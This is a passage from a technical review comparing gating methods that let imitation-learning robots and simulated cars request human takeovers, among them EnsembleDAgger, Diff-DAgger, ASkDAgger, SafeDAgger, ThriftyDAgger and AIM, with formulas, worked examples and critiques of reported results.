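Suppose there is room on both sides of the roadblock and the expert sometimes passes on the left and sometimes on the right. Five policies might then output 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, −0.8 and −0.7. The variance is 0.55, far above the threshold, although the state is familiar and any one of the five policies would get the car past. If a single policy has control, this is a false request. If the car carries out the mean action, as in *EnsembleDAgger*, the request is justified even though the state is familiar, because the mean of 0.16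 steers the car into the block.

The same problem can also make the gate miss unfamiliar states. Designers often set the threshold from the variances on the training data, for example so that 99 per cent of them fall below it. If the training data contain many states with two good solutions, those variances are large, and the threshold becomes too high for the gate to react to unfamiliar states.

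Lee and colleagues' alternative is for diffusion policies, a type of policy now common in robot manipulation. During training, a computer adds random noise to the expert's action, or more often to a short sequence of actions, and the network learns to work out what was added. To choose an action in use, it starts from pure noise and removes it in steps. Two good solutions cause no trouble, since the process can end at either of them. *Diff-DAgger* uses the training error as its signal of novelty. In a simple form, the error for a proposed action $a$ in state $s$ is

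$$\ell(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,k}\,\big\|\epsilon-f_\theta\big(s,\ \sqrt{\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\alpha_k}\,\epsilon,\ k\big)\big\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise, $k$ says how much of it there is, $\alpha_k$ sets the mix of action and noise, and $f_\theta$ is the network's guess at the noise. The gate adds noise to the policy's own proposed action 512 times and averages the error. If the network has seen similar actions in similar states, the error is small, whether the action passes the block on the left or on the right. The gate requests a takeover when the error exceeds a chosen quantile of the errors on the training data, usually the 99th percentile, for one or two checks in a row.

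To compare gates, Lee and colleagues trained simulated robot arms until they succeeded in very roughly half of their attempts, then ran 100 episodes without help and recorded whether each gate would have requested it. In one version of the pushing task, the demonstrations came from two experts that turned the object in opposite directions.

| Task | Ensemble: failed episodes without a request | Ensemble: successful episodes with a request | Diff-DAgger: failed episodes without a request | Diff-DAgger: successful episodes with a request |
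|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 19% | 69% | 12% | 23% |
| Pushing, one expert | 0% | 89% | 17% | 8% |
| Pushing, two experts | 71% | 10% | 0% | 48% |

With one expert, the ensemble gate requested help in nearly every episode, so it missed no failures but did little to distinguish them from successes. With two experts, it missed most failures, as one would expect if the threshold had become too high. *Diff-DAgger* did better overall but still requested help in almost half of the successful episodes with two experts. The published figures for a fourth task, plugging in a charger, cannot all be right, because the ensemble gate's overall accuracy of 0.37 is higher than both of the rates it should fall between.

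The choice of gate also affected what the robots learned. In seven of eight simulated comparisons, training with the ensemble gate produced a worse policy than behaviour cloning on the same number of demonstrations. *Diff-DAgger* outperformed both in all eight. On a real robot, Lee and colleagues compared it only with behaviour cloning. It stacked cubes in 80 per cent of 20 attempts, compared with 60 per cent for behaviour cloning, and loaded bread into a toaster in 95 per cent, compared with 80 per cent. It was also faster than the ensemble gate, because it trains one policy instead of five.

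These results call for caution, partly because all the gates used the same settings, which may have suited the diffusion error better than the variance. The count is also by episode, so a request just after the robot drops an object counts the same as one just before. In one plugging episode that Lee and colleagues describe, *Diff-DAgger* did request help as the charger began to slip, while the ensemble gate made no request before time ran out.

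### Steering the threshold towards a target

Even with a better signal, the designer still has to choose a threshold for requesting help. Most people would find it easier to say how many mistakes they are willing to miss. Luijkx and colleagues' ASkDAgger lets the designer set a target for sensitivity, the share of the policy's wrong actions that lead to a request, and adjusts the threshold to meet it. At a sensitivity of 90 per cent, one wrong action in ten goes ahead without a request. The designer can instead set a target for specificity, the share of correct actions that go ahead without a request, or a minimum success rate for the human and robot together.

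The method depends on feedback about the policy's plans. When the robot requests help, it shows the expert its plan, and the expert approves or rejects it. The gate then updates its threshold in several steps.

1. It collects recent cases and corrects their uncertainty values for the general drift as the policy improves.
2. It fits a curve that gives the probability of a wrong plan at each level of uncertainty.
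3. It uses this curve to fill in a guess, right or wrong, for every case in which the expert gave no verdict.
4. It chooses the threshold that would have caught the required share of wrong plans. It repeats the guessing several times and takes the median threshold.

The robot also makes some requests at random, whatever its uncertainty. Without them, the expert would never see the plans with low uncertainty and the gate could not learn how often those are wrong. If $p$ is the probability of a random request and $\sigma$ is the sensitivity of the threshold alone, the overall sensitivity is

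$$\sigma + p(1-\sigma).$$

For a target of 90 per cent with $p=0.2$, the threshold alone must catch 87.5 per cent of the wrong plans. If the recent cases include eight wrong plans, the threshold must lie below the uncertainty of seven of them. Random requests then catch a fifth of the remaining 12.5 per cent, which adds the 2.5 per cent needed to reach the target.

Luijkx and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on a network learning to recognise handwritten digits. For every target tested from 0.1 to 0.9, the sensitivity over the whole of training was within 0.01 of the target. Without the guesses in step 3, a target of 0.9 gave a sensitivity of only 0.63. The gate also maintained its target sensitivity of 0.9 on simulated tabletop tasks and while a real robot arm learned to put bolts into a model engine.

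Meeting the sensitivity target does not make the uncertainty signal more informative. The published figures for digits imply that the gate with a 0.9 target made requests, including the random ones, in about 45 per cent of the cases that the network would have got right. If uncertainty is a poor guide to error, high sensitivity requires many false requests. The target also treats all wrong actions alike, so the tenth that the gate misses could include the most dangerous ones.

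ASkDAgger suits decisions such as which bolt to pick up and where to put it, because the expert has time to inspect the plan. In the engine task, approving a plan took about 4 seconds and giving a new answer took about 7. An expert could not approve each steering command of a moving car this way, although Luijkx and colleagues suggest that the threshold method might still work if the robot slows down.

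### Uncertainty-gated advice in driving

Recent driving research has combined disagreement with another kind of uncertainty. In *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions that have no traffic lights or signs. The car learned by trial and error for a reward (reinforcement learning) and could request advice from a rule-based driving program. The gate's function is the same as in imitation learning with a human, though the learning method and the source of help differ.

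The car's network has several output heads, each of which learns from a different part of the past data and predicts how well each action will turn out. Disagreement among the heads indicates an unfamiliar state. The gate also measures the spread of the worse outcomes that the heads predict for the car's intended action. This spread can be large at a junction where a building hides oncoming traffic, even if the car has been there many times. The gate requests advice when either value is high compared with its recent values. Such a threshold adapts as the network becomes more certain, but it does not measure mistakes. If it is set at the 90th percentile and the uncertainty has levelled off, the gate will request advice at least a tenth of the time, even if the policy is already excellent.

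With expert advice, the share of successful crossings rose from 67 to 74 per cent in fairly dense traffic and from 55 to 61 per cent in the densest traffic. These gains are modest, given three training runs per method and standard deviations of about 3 to 7 points. They appeared when the expert drove for five steps and the car then had to wait five steps before another request. When the expert took over for a single step at a time, success was 67 and 53 per cent, no better than without advice. Abouelazm and colleagues compared their method only with the same learner without advice and with variants of their own design, so it is unclear whether the same amount of advice at random moments would have helped as much.

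### Confident mistakes and harmless novelty

All these gates can fail in two ways that no choice of threshold will fix. The more dangerous failure occurs when every policy in the ensemble makes the same mistake. Suppose the roadblock is grey and looks like the road surface to the car's camera. All five policies steer straight on, with outputs such as 0.02, 0.01, 0.00, −0.01 and −0.02. The variance is 0.0002, the same as on the open straight, so the gate does not request help. Resampling does not help, because none of the resampled datasets contains a grey roadblock. Enlarging the ensemble does not help either, because the added policies would have the same gap in their data.

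Policies can also agree on a wrong action in familiar states. If every policy starts its lane change slightly too late, their agreement doesn't show whether the timing is right. Menda and colleagues point out that the doubt rule allows an arbitrarily large departure from the expert's action if the state is familiar enough. *EnsembleDAgger* therefore also checks the discrepancy between the policy's action and the expert's, which is possible only while an expert is supplying actions.

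ASkDAgger's random requests for help are a partial substitute. They sometimes expose a confident mistake, which ASkDAgger then gives the highest priority in retraining. With $p=0.2$, however, the robot still carries out four out of five of the wrong plans below the threshold. Random requests therefore improve the next policy more than they protect the robot now. That may be acceptable when a robot picks up the wrong bolt, but not when a car is heading for a roadblock.

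The other failure is requesting help in an unfamiliar but harmless state, such as an empty, straight road with fresh markings. The request is unnecessary for safety, but the new demonstration may still be useful for training because it fills a gap in the data. Novelty is therefore a reasonable way to choose training data, but a weaker reason to request help after training has ended, when each request only interrupts someone.

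Familiar states can also be dangerous, which matters more for safety. For instance, the ensemble's doubt is low in the narrow gap beside the roadblock because the recordings cover that gap well. Menda and colleagues call such places bottleneck states and admit that their method conflates safety with familiarity. Kelly and colleagues' collision figures show that safety and familiarity can coincide on a road where the expert keeps well clear of obstacles. There is much less reason to expect this in tasks such as plugging in a charger, where the expert has to work close to failure every time.

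To address the limits of novelty, researchers usually combine it with a signal that is more directly about consequences. One such signal is the spread of bad outcomes in Abouelazm and colleagues' gate, which can be high even at a familiar junction. They also used this signal without an expert, making the trained car brake to a stop whenever the spread was unusually large. Success in fairly dense traffic rose from 74 to 76 per cent. ThriftyDAgger combines novelty with risk, and AIM learns from past interventions. These gates could still miss a grey roadblock if nothing in their training data showed that it was dangerous.

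## Requesting help when failure is likely

Training a gate on the policy's own record, including its mistakes, provides more direct evidence than novelty that the policy needs help. SafeDAgger predicts whether the policy's action will differ from the expert's. The later ThriftyDAgger predicts whether the policy will fail to complete the task, and combines that prediction with novelty.

### Predicting disagreement with the expert

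Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, developed SafeDAgger in the racing simulator TORCS. The policy received small images from a camera at the front of the car and output a steering angle between −1 and 1 and a decision whether to brake. The expert was a program with access to the car's exact position and speed and its distance to other cars. It followed its lane, and when it came up behind a slower car, it changed lanes to pass if there was room and braked if there wasn't.

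SafeDAgger adds a second network, the safety classifier, which marks each state as safe or unsafe. Its input is the output of the policy network's last convolutional (image-processing) layer, so it works from the same view of the road as the policy. In the training data, a state counts as unsafe if the policy's steering is too far from the expert's:

$$\big(\pi_{\text{steer}}(s)-a^*_{\text{steer}}\big)^2>\tau.$$

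Zhang and Cho set $\tau$ to 0.0025, which corresponds to a steering difference of 0.05. By this rule, about 22 per cent of the first policy's training examples were unsafe. Labelling an example requires the expert's action, but running the trained classifier does not. A robot-gated method can therefore use the classifier to request takeovers, but it cannot use *EnsembleDAgger*'s discrepancy rule to do so.

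Training goes as follows.

1. The expert drives and records two datasets, one for the policy and an extra one for the classifier. The extra one matters because a policy fits its own training data unusually well, so those data alone would make it look too reliable.
2. Train the policy, compare its steering with the expert's in both datasets, and train the classifier on the resulting labels.
3. Let the policy drive. Whenever the classifier marks a state as unsafe, the expert takes over.
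4. Keep only the states marked as unsafe, with the expert's actions, and add them to the policy's dataset.
5. Retrain the policy, then retrain the classifier on the new policy's errors, and return to step 3.

Zhang and Cho trained on seven tracks with 40 other cars and tested on three new tracks. Over three rounds, SafeDAgger added 30,000, 30,000 and 10,000 examples. DAgger received the same number each round, drawn at random from up to 390,000 labelled states. After the third round, the SafeDAgger policy completed its test laps without leaving the track or damaging the car, while DAgger improved more slowly. With the classifier on, even the policy trained only on the initial demonstrations drove perfectly. With that policy, the expert had control 7 per cent of the time on empty tracks and 11 per cent in traffic, and this share fell as training went on.

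These results were encouraging for 2016, but each test covered at most three laps of each track, and the expert was a program that could take over instantly, whereas a person needs some warning. In one additional run, the classifier learned to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. A car travels 22 metres in that time at 50 miles per hour, about the highest speed the simulation was set up for.

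The training loop also does not correct the classifier when it wrongly marks a state as safe. After the initial recordings, the expert labels only the states marked as unsafe, so the misclassified state never enters the dataset. ASkDAgger's random requests would help. Zhang and Cho argue that SafeDAgger keeps much of DAgger's theoretical guarantee if $\tau$ rises gradually until no state counts as unsafe. But at that point the gate would no longer protect the car, and the algorithm as written would collect no new examples.

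### Harmless disagreement and dangerous agreement

SafeDAgger counts a policy as safe in a given state if it steers much as the expert would. In Zhang and Cho's 20 sample images, the classifier seems to have marked states as unsafe when other cars were near or the car was entering a sharp curve, which are sensible places to ask for help. But the label doesn't account for braking, so a policy that drives straight into the back of a slower car counts as safe if the expert would also have steered straight while braking.

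Including the brake would fix that case. Hoque and colleagues object to action discrepancy more generally, even when a classifier predicts it perfectly. A gripper moving through free space can deviate far from the expert's action without consequence, but the same deviation ruins the attempt when the gripper is closing on an object. Their examples of such bottlenecks include moving a fork close to someone's mouth and putting an object on a shelf without disturbing its neighbours.

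On the roadblock course, suppose the policy steers at 0.10 on the open straight, where the expert would steer at 0. The squared difference is 0.01, four times the threshold, so the gate requests an unnecessary takeover. Beside the block, the policy steers at 0.04 and the expert would again steer at 0. The squared difference is 0.0016, which is below the threshold, so the gate makes no request and the car scrapes the block. Menda and colleagues described this difficulty with a single fixed threshold.

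Discrepancy can also appear too late. The expert starts its lane change forty metres before the block, so at forty-five metres it is still holding its course. A policy that has never learned to change lanes does the same, so the discrepancy is zero even though the policy is going to crash.

In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Simulated Driving*, the published version of their paper, Zhang and Cho compare the classifier to a value function, which estimates how well a policy will do from a given state onwards. The comparison is loose because the classifier's label covers only a single step. They also suggest giving the classifier an action as input, along with its existing inputs, which would make it more like a Q-function. ThriftyDAgger uses a Q-function to predict success at the task instead of agreement with the expert.

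### Estimating the chance of success

Hoque and colleagues begin with the states that count as success, which they call the goal set $\mathcal{G}$. For the car, these are the states at the end of the road. The Q-function is

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_{t+k}\in\mathcal{G}\}\right],$$

where the term in braces contributes 1 in a goal state and 0 elsewhere. The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal, so at most one term of the sum is not zero. The discount $\gamma$ makes a distant success count slightly less than a near one. With the value of 0.9999 that they used, a success 175 steps away still counts as 0.98. $Q(s,a)$ is therefore close to the probability of success if the robot takes action $a$ now and the policy controls every later step. Risk is what remains:

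$$\text{Risk}(s)=1-\hat Q(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $\hat Q$ is the network's estimate of $Q$.

The network learns from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, the action taken and the next state. For each transition, training moves the estimate towards the target

$$y_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s_t\in\mathcal{G},\\[2pt] \gamma\,\hat Q\big(s_{t+1},\pi(s_{t+1})\big) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

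by reducing the squared difference between them. At the end of the road the target is 1. One step earlier it is 0.9999 times the estimate for the end, and so on back along the road, so success gradually raises the estimates for the states that led to it. Suppose that half of the policy's recorded runs through a certain state get past the roadblock and half hit it. The targets there will be close to 1 in half the cases and close to 0 in the other half. The estimate with the smallest squared error is their average, so the risk is about 0.5.

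The target uses the action that the policy would choose next, whoever was in control when the transition was recorded, so the network can learn from the expert's data without simply learning that the expert succeeds. But the estimate then depends on what happens after the policy's own actions, and the expert's data contains few of those, so ThriftyDAgger also trains the Q-function on the policy's unaided attempts.

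The formula has no separate label for a crash. A wrecked car stays wrecked, so its target is 0.9999 times its current estimate, and the estimate can only fall towards zero through many small updates. Hoque and colleagues point out that the network's estimates don't have to be exact, because the gate only uses them to tell risky states from others. Making that distinction still requires training the network on enough failures.

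### Novel or risky

ThriftyDAgger measures novelty by the variance of an ensemble of five policies, as *EnsembleDAgger* does. It requests a takeover if

$$\text{Novelty}(s)>\delta \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s)>\beta.$$

The two signals trigger requests on different parts of the road. In the familiar gap beside the block, novelty triggers no request. But if the policy has hit the block in three of its last ten attempts from there, its estimated risk is about 0.3, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 and triggers a request. In the blocked lane, where the car has rarely been, the risk estimate may be meaningless, but the variance is high enough to trigger a request by itself.

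Hoque and colleagues chose "or" partly for this second reason. They warn that the learned risk estimate should be trusted only near its training data. Under their rule, risk affects the decision only in states that the ensemble classifies as familiar, where the estimate should be most reliable.

### A threshold set by a request budget

Variance and risk estimates have no obvious thresholds, so ThriftyDAgger lets the human specify the share of time steps in which the robot may ask for help, and derives both thresholds from past scores. If that share is 1 per cent, each threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores in the states the policy has visited so far.

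Suppose the robot has stored 1,000 risk scores and the 990th lowest is 0.62. Then $\beta=0.62$, and ten scores lie above it. If the next 1,000 steps are similar, about ten will exceed this threshold. Setting $\delta$ the same way from 1,000 novelty scores means about ten steps will exceed it too. Some steps may exceed both thresholds, so about 10 to 20 steps qualify for a request. There can be fewer takeovers than that, because several risky steps in a row lead to only one.

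The method recalculates the thresholds after every episode. In the ring experiment described below, with a budget of 1 per cent, Hoque and colleagues measured switching rates of 1.15 per cent for novelty and 0.79 per cent for risk. Each rate is close to the budget, but the human has to answer both kinds of request. The reported totals of 84 takeovers and 5,847 steps under robot control give a combined rate of about 1.4 per cent.

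Setting the risk threshold as a quantile requires no knowledge of the task, but it makes the threshold relative. If an early policy would fail from 300 of the 1,000 stored states, only the ten with the highest scores lie above the threshold, and the other 290 are missed unless they are flagged as novel. If a later policy succeeds from all 1,000, ten still lie above the threshold. Abouelazm and colleagues' driving gate has the same drawback. Cai and colleagues criticise preset rates because they do not adjust as the agent becomes proficient. ASkDAgger instead sets a target sensitivity and lets the number of requests vary.

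The budget also limits the number of requests but not the length of each takeover, which can be long. ThriftyDAgger returns control once the risk is below its median and the policy's action is close enough to the human's, a much stricter test than the one for starting a takeover.

### Experiments with a ring, blocks and a cable

The main experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a ring and place it over a peg. Both grasping the ring and threading it onto the peg are bottlenecks. A person controlled the arm through a keyboard, and the simulation paused until each key press. All the interactive methods started from the same 30 demonstrations, which contained 2,687 actions, and then trained for 10,000 more steps. ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1 per cent. After training, Hoque and colleagues ran each policy 100 times without help.

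The experiments compared ThriftyDAgger with SafeDAgger, the human-gated HG-DAgger, LazyDAgger (a version of SafeDAgger with longer takeovers), and two reduced versions of ThriftyDAgger. The table shows how much the human did during the 10,000 steps, calculated by subtracting the initial demonstrations from the published totals.

| Method | Takeovers | Human actions during training | Unaided successes out of 100 |
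|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48 |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49 |

Behaviour cloning with 15 extra demonstrations also succeeded 24 times, so SafeDAgger's 334 interruptions helped no more than a few extra recordings. ThriftyDAgger did best, with 73 successes, and even beat a human who chose when to step in by 16. That gap has a margin of error of about 13 in either direction. The margin accounts for luck in the test runs but not for differences between training runs, which can be large in imitation learning.

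The amount of human data is a bigger problem for the comparison. The human performed 42 per cent of the actions in ThriftyDAgger's training, about two and a half times as many as in HG-DAgger's. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge the extra actions and attribute them to the strict test for returning control. They argue that the burden is similar when switching attention is harder on the human than the work itself. That may be right, but the policy still had more human data to learn from, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from asking for help at better moments.

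Without novelty, ThriftyDAgger collected more human actions than HG-DAgger and still did worse, so the quantity of data cannot fully explain the differences in performance. Removing risk cut the human's actions by more than three quarters, because risk also helps decide when to return control. The accompanying fall from 73 to 49 could come from worse timing, less data or both.

With help available after training, ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger each completed all 20 attempts, while SafeDAgger completed 17 and LazyDAgger 11. Twenty successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. During training, when the policy was weaker, 10 of ThriftyDAgger's 86 episodes failed despite the gate, while none of HG-DAgger's 83 did. Failure meant running out of time, which may have happened during a takeover in some episodes, but a person watching throughout still prevented failures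 that the gate did not.

ThriftyDAgger did not keep its advantage over human gating on a harder task, stacking one block on another. It succeeded in 52 of 100 unaided attempts, compared with 56 for HG-DAgger, and again used more human actions, about 4,200 compared with 2,900. Removing the risk signal reduced its successes to 31, and removing the novelty signal reduced them to 8. Both signals seem to matter, but their relative importance depends on the task.

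Hoque and colleagues also tested the methods on a real surgical robot, which had to route a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs using only camera images. After 25 demonstrations and 1,500 further steps, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 unaided attempts, HG-DAgger in 10, and behaviour cloning on the initial demonstrations in none. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger used similar numbers of human actions this time, 347 and 301, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But a difference of two attempts in 15 could easily be due to chance. The software also kept the robot from moving into the pegs, so the experiment could not show whether the gate prevents collisions. A separate study with ten people supervising three simulated robots tested how much human attention the method demands.

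### Where the risk estimate fails

Training the Q-function requires knowing when the robot has succeeded. A simulator can check whether the ring is on the peg. On a real robot, someone has to write a reliable test or judge each attempt, and some tasks have no clear end. A car that must drive safely all day has no single goal state, so the designer would have to divide the drive into shorter tasks or redefine success.

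The need for failures is a more awkward problem, because a good gate prevents the failures that the risk estimate learns from. ThriftyDAgger obtains them by letting the policy attempt the task without help. In the ring experiment, it collected 10 such episodes every 2,000 steps, or about 50 during training. If a car did the same on the roadblock course and crashed in half of its attempts, it would crash about 25 times. This is acceptable in a simulator or when the worst outcome is a dropped ring, but it defeats the purpose of the gate where failure causes serious harm. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) object to gates of this type for the same reason. Lee and colleagues add that the extra episodes and the second network slow each round of training.

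The risk estimate can be wrong without warning in states far from the training data. The grey roadblock that looks like open road is again the hardest case. If the Q-function has learned that cars on clear roads nearly always arrive, it might give this state a risk of 0.02. The "or" rule protects against a bad risk estimate only if the ensemble flags the state as unfamiliar, and here it does not. Both signals come from much the same recordings, so they can fail together.

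Independent evidence on how well the gate predicts failure is mixed. In the simulated manipulation tasks that Lee and colleagues used to test *Diff-DAgger*, ThriftyDAgger missed 5 per cent of failed episodes in cube stacking and none in pushing with one expert, but it also requested help in 79 and 98 per cent of successful episodes, respectively. With two experts, it missed 42 per cent of failures, compared with 71 per cent for the ensemble alone, so the risk estimate does seem to catch some failures that novelty alone misses. Per-step thresholds make false requests in successful episodes likely. If each step independently had a 1 per cent chance of triggering a request, 45 per cent of 60-step episodes would contain at least one.

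Later comparisons do not always test the same gate. Luijkx and colleagues, for instance, adapted ThriftyDAgger to a policy that scores every pixel of an image as a place to act, and defined risk as one minus the highest score. This measures the policy's confidence in its next action, so a poor result is weak evidence against a Q-function trained on successes and failures.

ThriftyDAgger's requests can also come late. In the charger task that Lee and colleagues describe, it requested help at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger, compared with 9.1 seconds for *Diff-DAgger*. Hoque and colleagues describe a ring wedged against the side of the peg as typical of the states their gate marked as risky. A person can free a wedged ring or pick up a charger, so a late request only delays the task. For the car at the roadblock, the threshold has to be low enough to trigger a request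 while there is still room to brake, and a request budget does not guarantee that.

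## Learning when to ask from past human interventions

A person supervising a robot decides when to take over, which is the decision a robot-gated method has to automate. Takeovers provide examples of states where the robot needed help, and periods without a takeover provide examples of states where it didn't. A gate can learn from these examples directly, without the recorded failures that ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate depends on, but the examples have to reflect good judgement.

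### What taking over and staying out reveal

HG-DAgger trains only on the steps in which the expert had control and discards the rest. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argued in *Learning from Interventions* that the discarded steps are informative too. If an expert watches the policy drive and does not intervene, the policy's actions are good enough, even if the expert would have chosen different ones.

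Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, sorts the steps of each episode into three groups. Steps well before a takeover count as good enough, the last few steps before it count as bad, and the expert's own steps are actions to copy. The method then learns a function $Q(s,a)$ that, unlike most Q-functions, is a cost, so the policy chooses the action with the lowest value. With a threshold $B$ between good enough and bad, the losses for the three groups are

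$$\begin{aligned}
\text{good enough:}\quad & \max(0,\;Q(s,a)-B)\\
\text{bad:}\quad & \max(0,\;B-Q(s,a))\\
\text{expert's action:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{a'}\max(0,\;Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')).
\end{aligned}$$

Suppose the car on the roadblock course drives for 100 steps, drifts towards the block in the wrong lane, and the expert takes over. If the last 15 steps count as bad, steps 1 to 85 should have costs below $B$ and steps 86 to 100 should have costs above it. With $B=0$, a cost of −0.4 at step 90 is too low by 0.4, so training raises it. The third loss is zero once the expert's action has the lowest cost of all available actions.

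The "bad" label discourages the policy from entering states where the expert has to intervene. A policy trained only on the expert's steps can learn to brake and swerve ten metres before the block, but nothing in its training discourages it from getting that close. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021), the longer journal version, shows that a policy can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the need for them. It also shows that, in theory, the first two losses are enough to learn a good policy, so an emergency stop button could replace the demonstrations.

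Expert Intervention Learning needed fewer expert actions in simulation than behaviour cloning, DAgger or HG-DAgger. On a real one-tenth-scale car, however, it needed 311 expert actions to get round a sharp corner without collisions, while HG-DAgger needed only 223. But the final HG-DAgger policy weaved, and its steering was about 60 per cent jerkier. Behaviour cloning still hit the corner after 24 full demonstrations. The extra labels seem to have improved the driving more than they saved the expert's time.

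The labels also depend on the expert's habits. When Spencer and colleagues varied how readily a simulated expert intervened, both extremes slowed learning. An overeager expert kept the policy from making mistakes it could learn from, while a passive one hardly taught it anything. In another driving game, the simulated expert judged similar-looking states inconsistently, and the policy soon stopped improving.

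Expert Intervention Learning is still human-gated, but its cost function estimates whether a person would step in, which is much of what a robot-gated method needs.

### Scores that spread through time

Most of AIM's components come from a second human-gated method, Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), described in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025). In PVP, the person takes over by pressing a button. During the takeover, the computer records both the person's action and the one the policy would have taken. Training pushes the Q-function towards +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's, and the policy learns to choose actions with high Q-values.

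These labels cover only the takeovers. PVP spreads them to other steps with a temporal-difference loss, which pulls each step's score towards a slightly reduced version of the next step's score. An unlabelled step that tends to lead to good steps therefore gets a good score.

When Peng and colleagues treated +1 and −1 as rewards, the policy learned nothing useful. The overridden action never happens, so the state that would have followed it is unknown and the calculation cannot include the −1. Only the +1 for human control remains, and the policy can collect it by driving badly enough to make the person take over.

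PVP worked well with real people. On a MetaDrive benchmark with traffic and obstacles, the policy reached its destination in 86 per cent of test runs after 40,000 training steps, of which a person drove 14,600. Without the temporal-difference loss, the success rate was 22 per cent. PVP assumes that the person pays attention throughout training, a requirement that AIM is designed to remove.

### AIM step by step

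AIM (Adaptive Intervention Mechanism) reverses PVP's signs, so a high Q-value means the expert would probably intervene. Cai and colleagues use the Q-function only to decide when to ask for help, and train the policy by ordinary imitation of the expert's actions.

1. For two warm-up episodes, the expert watches and takes over when necessary. The expert's steps go into one store and the policy's steps into another.
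2. Train a first Q-function on both stores. Set a request threshold $\beta$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$, both explained below.
3. From then on, the policy proposes an action $a_r$ at every step. If $Q(s,a_r)\le\beta$, the car carries it out.
4. If $Q(s,a_r)>\beta$, the gate requests a takeover. The expert drives, and the policy trains on the expert's actions as they come in.
5. During the takeover, the policy keeps proposing actions. The expert hands back when the squared distance between the two actions, $\|a_r-a_h\|^2$, is at most $\epsilon$.
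6. Update the Q-function and $\beta$ as new data arrive.

The Q-function's labels come from the states in which the expert had control. The expert's action $a_h$ gets −1, since nobody would correct it. The current policy's action in the same state gets +1, but only if it differs enough. Let $f$ equal 1 when $\|a_r-a_h\|^2>\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise. The loss for one state is then

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)+1\big)^2+f\cdot\big(Q(s,a_r)-1\big)^2.$$

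The temporal-difference loss covers the steps in both stores. For a step from $s$ to $s'$ it is

$$\Big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}\hat Q(s',a')\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat Q$ is a copy of the Q-function that changes more slowly, to keep training stable, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. If this loss alone determined the earlier scores, a score of 1 would become 0.61 fifty steps earlier and 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. The gate can therefore request a takeover before the policy does anything the expert would object to.

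The maximum in this formula is odd. In PVP, the best next action has the highest score, but with the signs reversed, the action most in need of correction does. Taken literally, the formula measures how bad the next step could be, regardless of what the policy would do. Using the policy's own next action, as ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate does, would fit AIM's purpose better.

The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the average squared distance between the policy's and the expert's actions over the states in the expert's store. The request threshold $\beta$ is the 95th percentile of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the states in the policy's store, where $\pi$ is the current policy.

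### One update with numbers

Suppose the warm-up gave a tolerance of $\epsilon=0.2$, and the car is ten metres from the roadblock in the blocked lane. The expert steers at 0.8 and brakes at −0.9. The policy would go straight with a little throttle, (0, 0.1). The squared distance between the two actions is $0.8^2+1.0^2=1.64$, far above the tolerance, so $f=1$.

The Q-function currently gives the expert's action a score of 0.2 and the policy's action 0.4. The loss is $1.2^2+0.6^2=1.80$. If one update moves each score a tenth of the way to its label, the expert's action drops to 0.08 and the policy's rises to 0.46. In a real network, both scores depend on the same weights, so they would not move this independently.

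The policy was driving one step earlier, and that step has a score of −0.30. Suppose the slower copy of the Q-function still gives 0.40 as the highest score in the next state. The target is then $0.99\times0.40=0.396$, and moving the score a tenth of the way there raises it to −0.23. If $\beta$ is 0.3, neither update would make the gate request help a step earlier, but repeated updates could.

After more training, the policy might propose (0.7, −0.8) in the blocked lane. The squared distance is now 0.02, so $f=0$ and this action no longer gets the +1 label or any other. Its score falls only because networks tend to give similar actions similar scores, and the expert's nearby action has the label −1.

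### Results

Cai and colleagues compared the methods on MetaDrive with a limit of 2,000 "expert-involved" steps. They tested the policies on roads not used in training and averaged each result over five training runs.

| Method | Who decides on takeovers | Expert's actions | All training steps | Success in testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network expert | – | – | – | 84% |
| AIM | Agent | 1,900 | 7,700 | 82% |
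| PVP | Expert | 400 | 2,000 | 62% |
| HG-DAgger | Expert | 900 | 2,000 | 61% |
| EnsembleDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 3,600 | 60% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Agent | 2,000 | 9,500 | 58% |
| Behaviour cloning | – | 2,000 | 2,000 | 33% |

AIM nearly matched its expert. It led the next method by 20 points, about three times the typical spread between training runs, so the lead is unlikely to be luck. Not every figure in the comparison is reliable, however. EnsembleDAgger's policy reportedly reached its destination in 60 per cent of runs but covered only 54 per cent of the route on average. Both figures can't be right for the same policy, because the successful runs alone would bring the average to at least 60 per cent.

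In MiniGrid, a grid of rooms with doors, AIM succeeded in 63 per cent of test runs, compared with 42 per cent for ThriftyDAgger and 34 per cent for PVP. An action in MiniGrid either matches the expert's or does not, so no tolerance is needed. The MiniGrid result is in one way the more impressive, because AIM used only about 400 expert actions, while ThriftyDAgger used 2,000.

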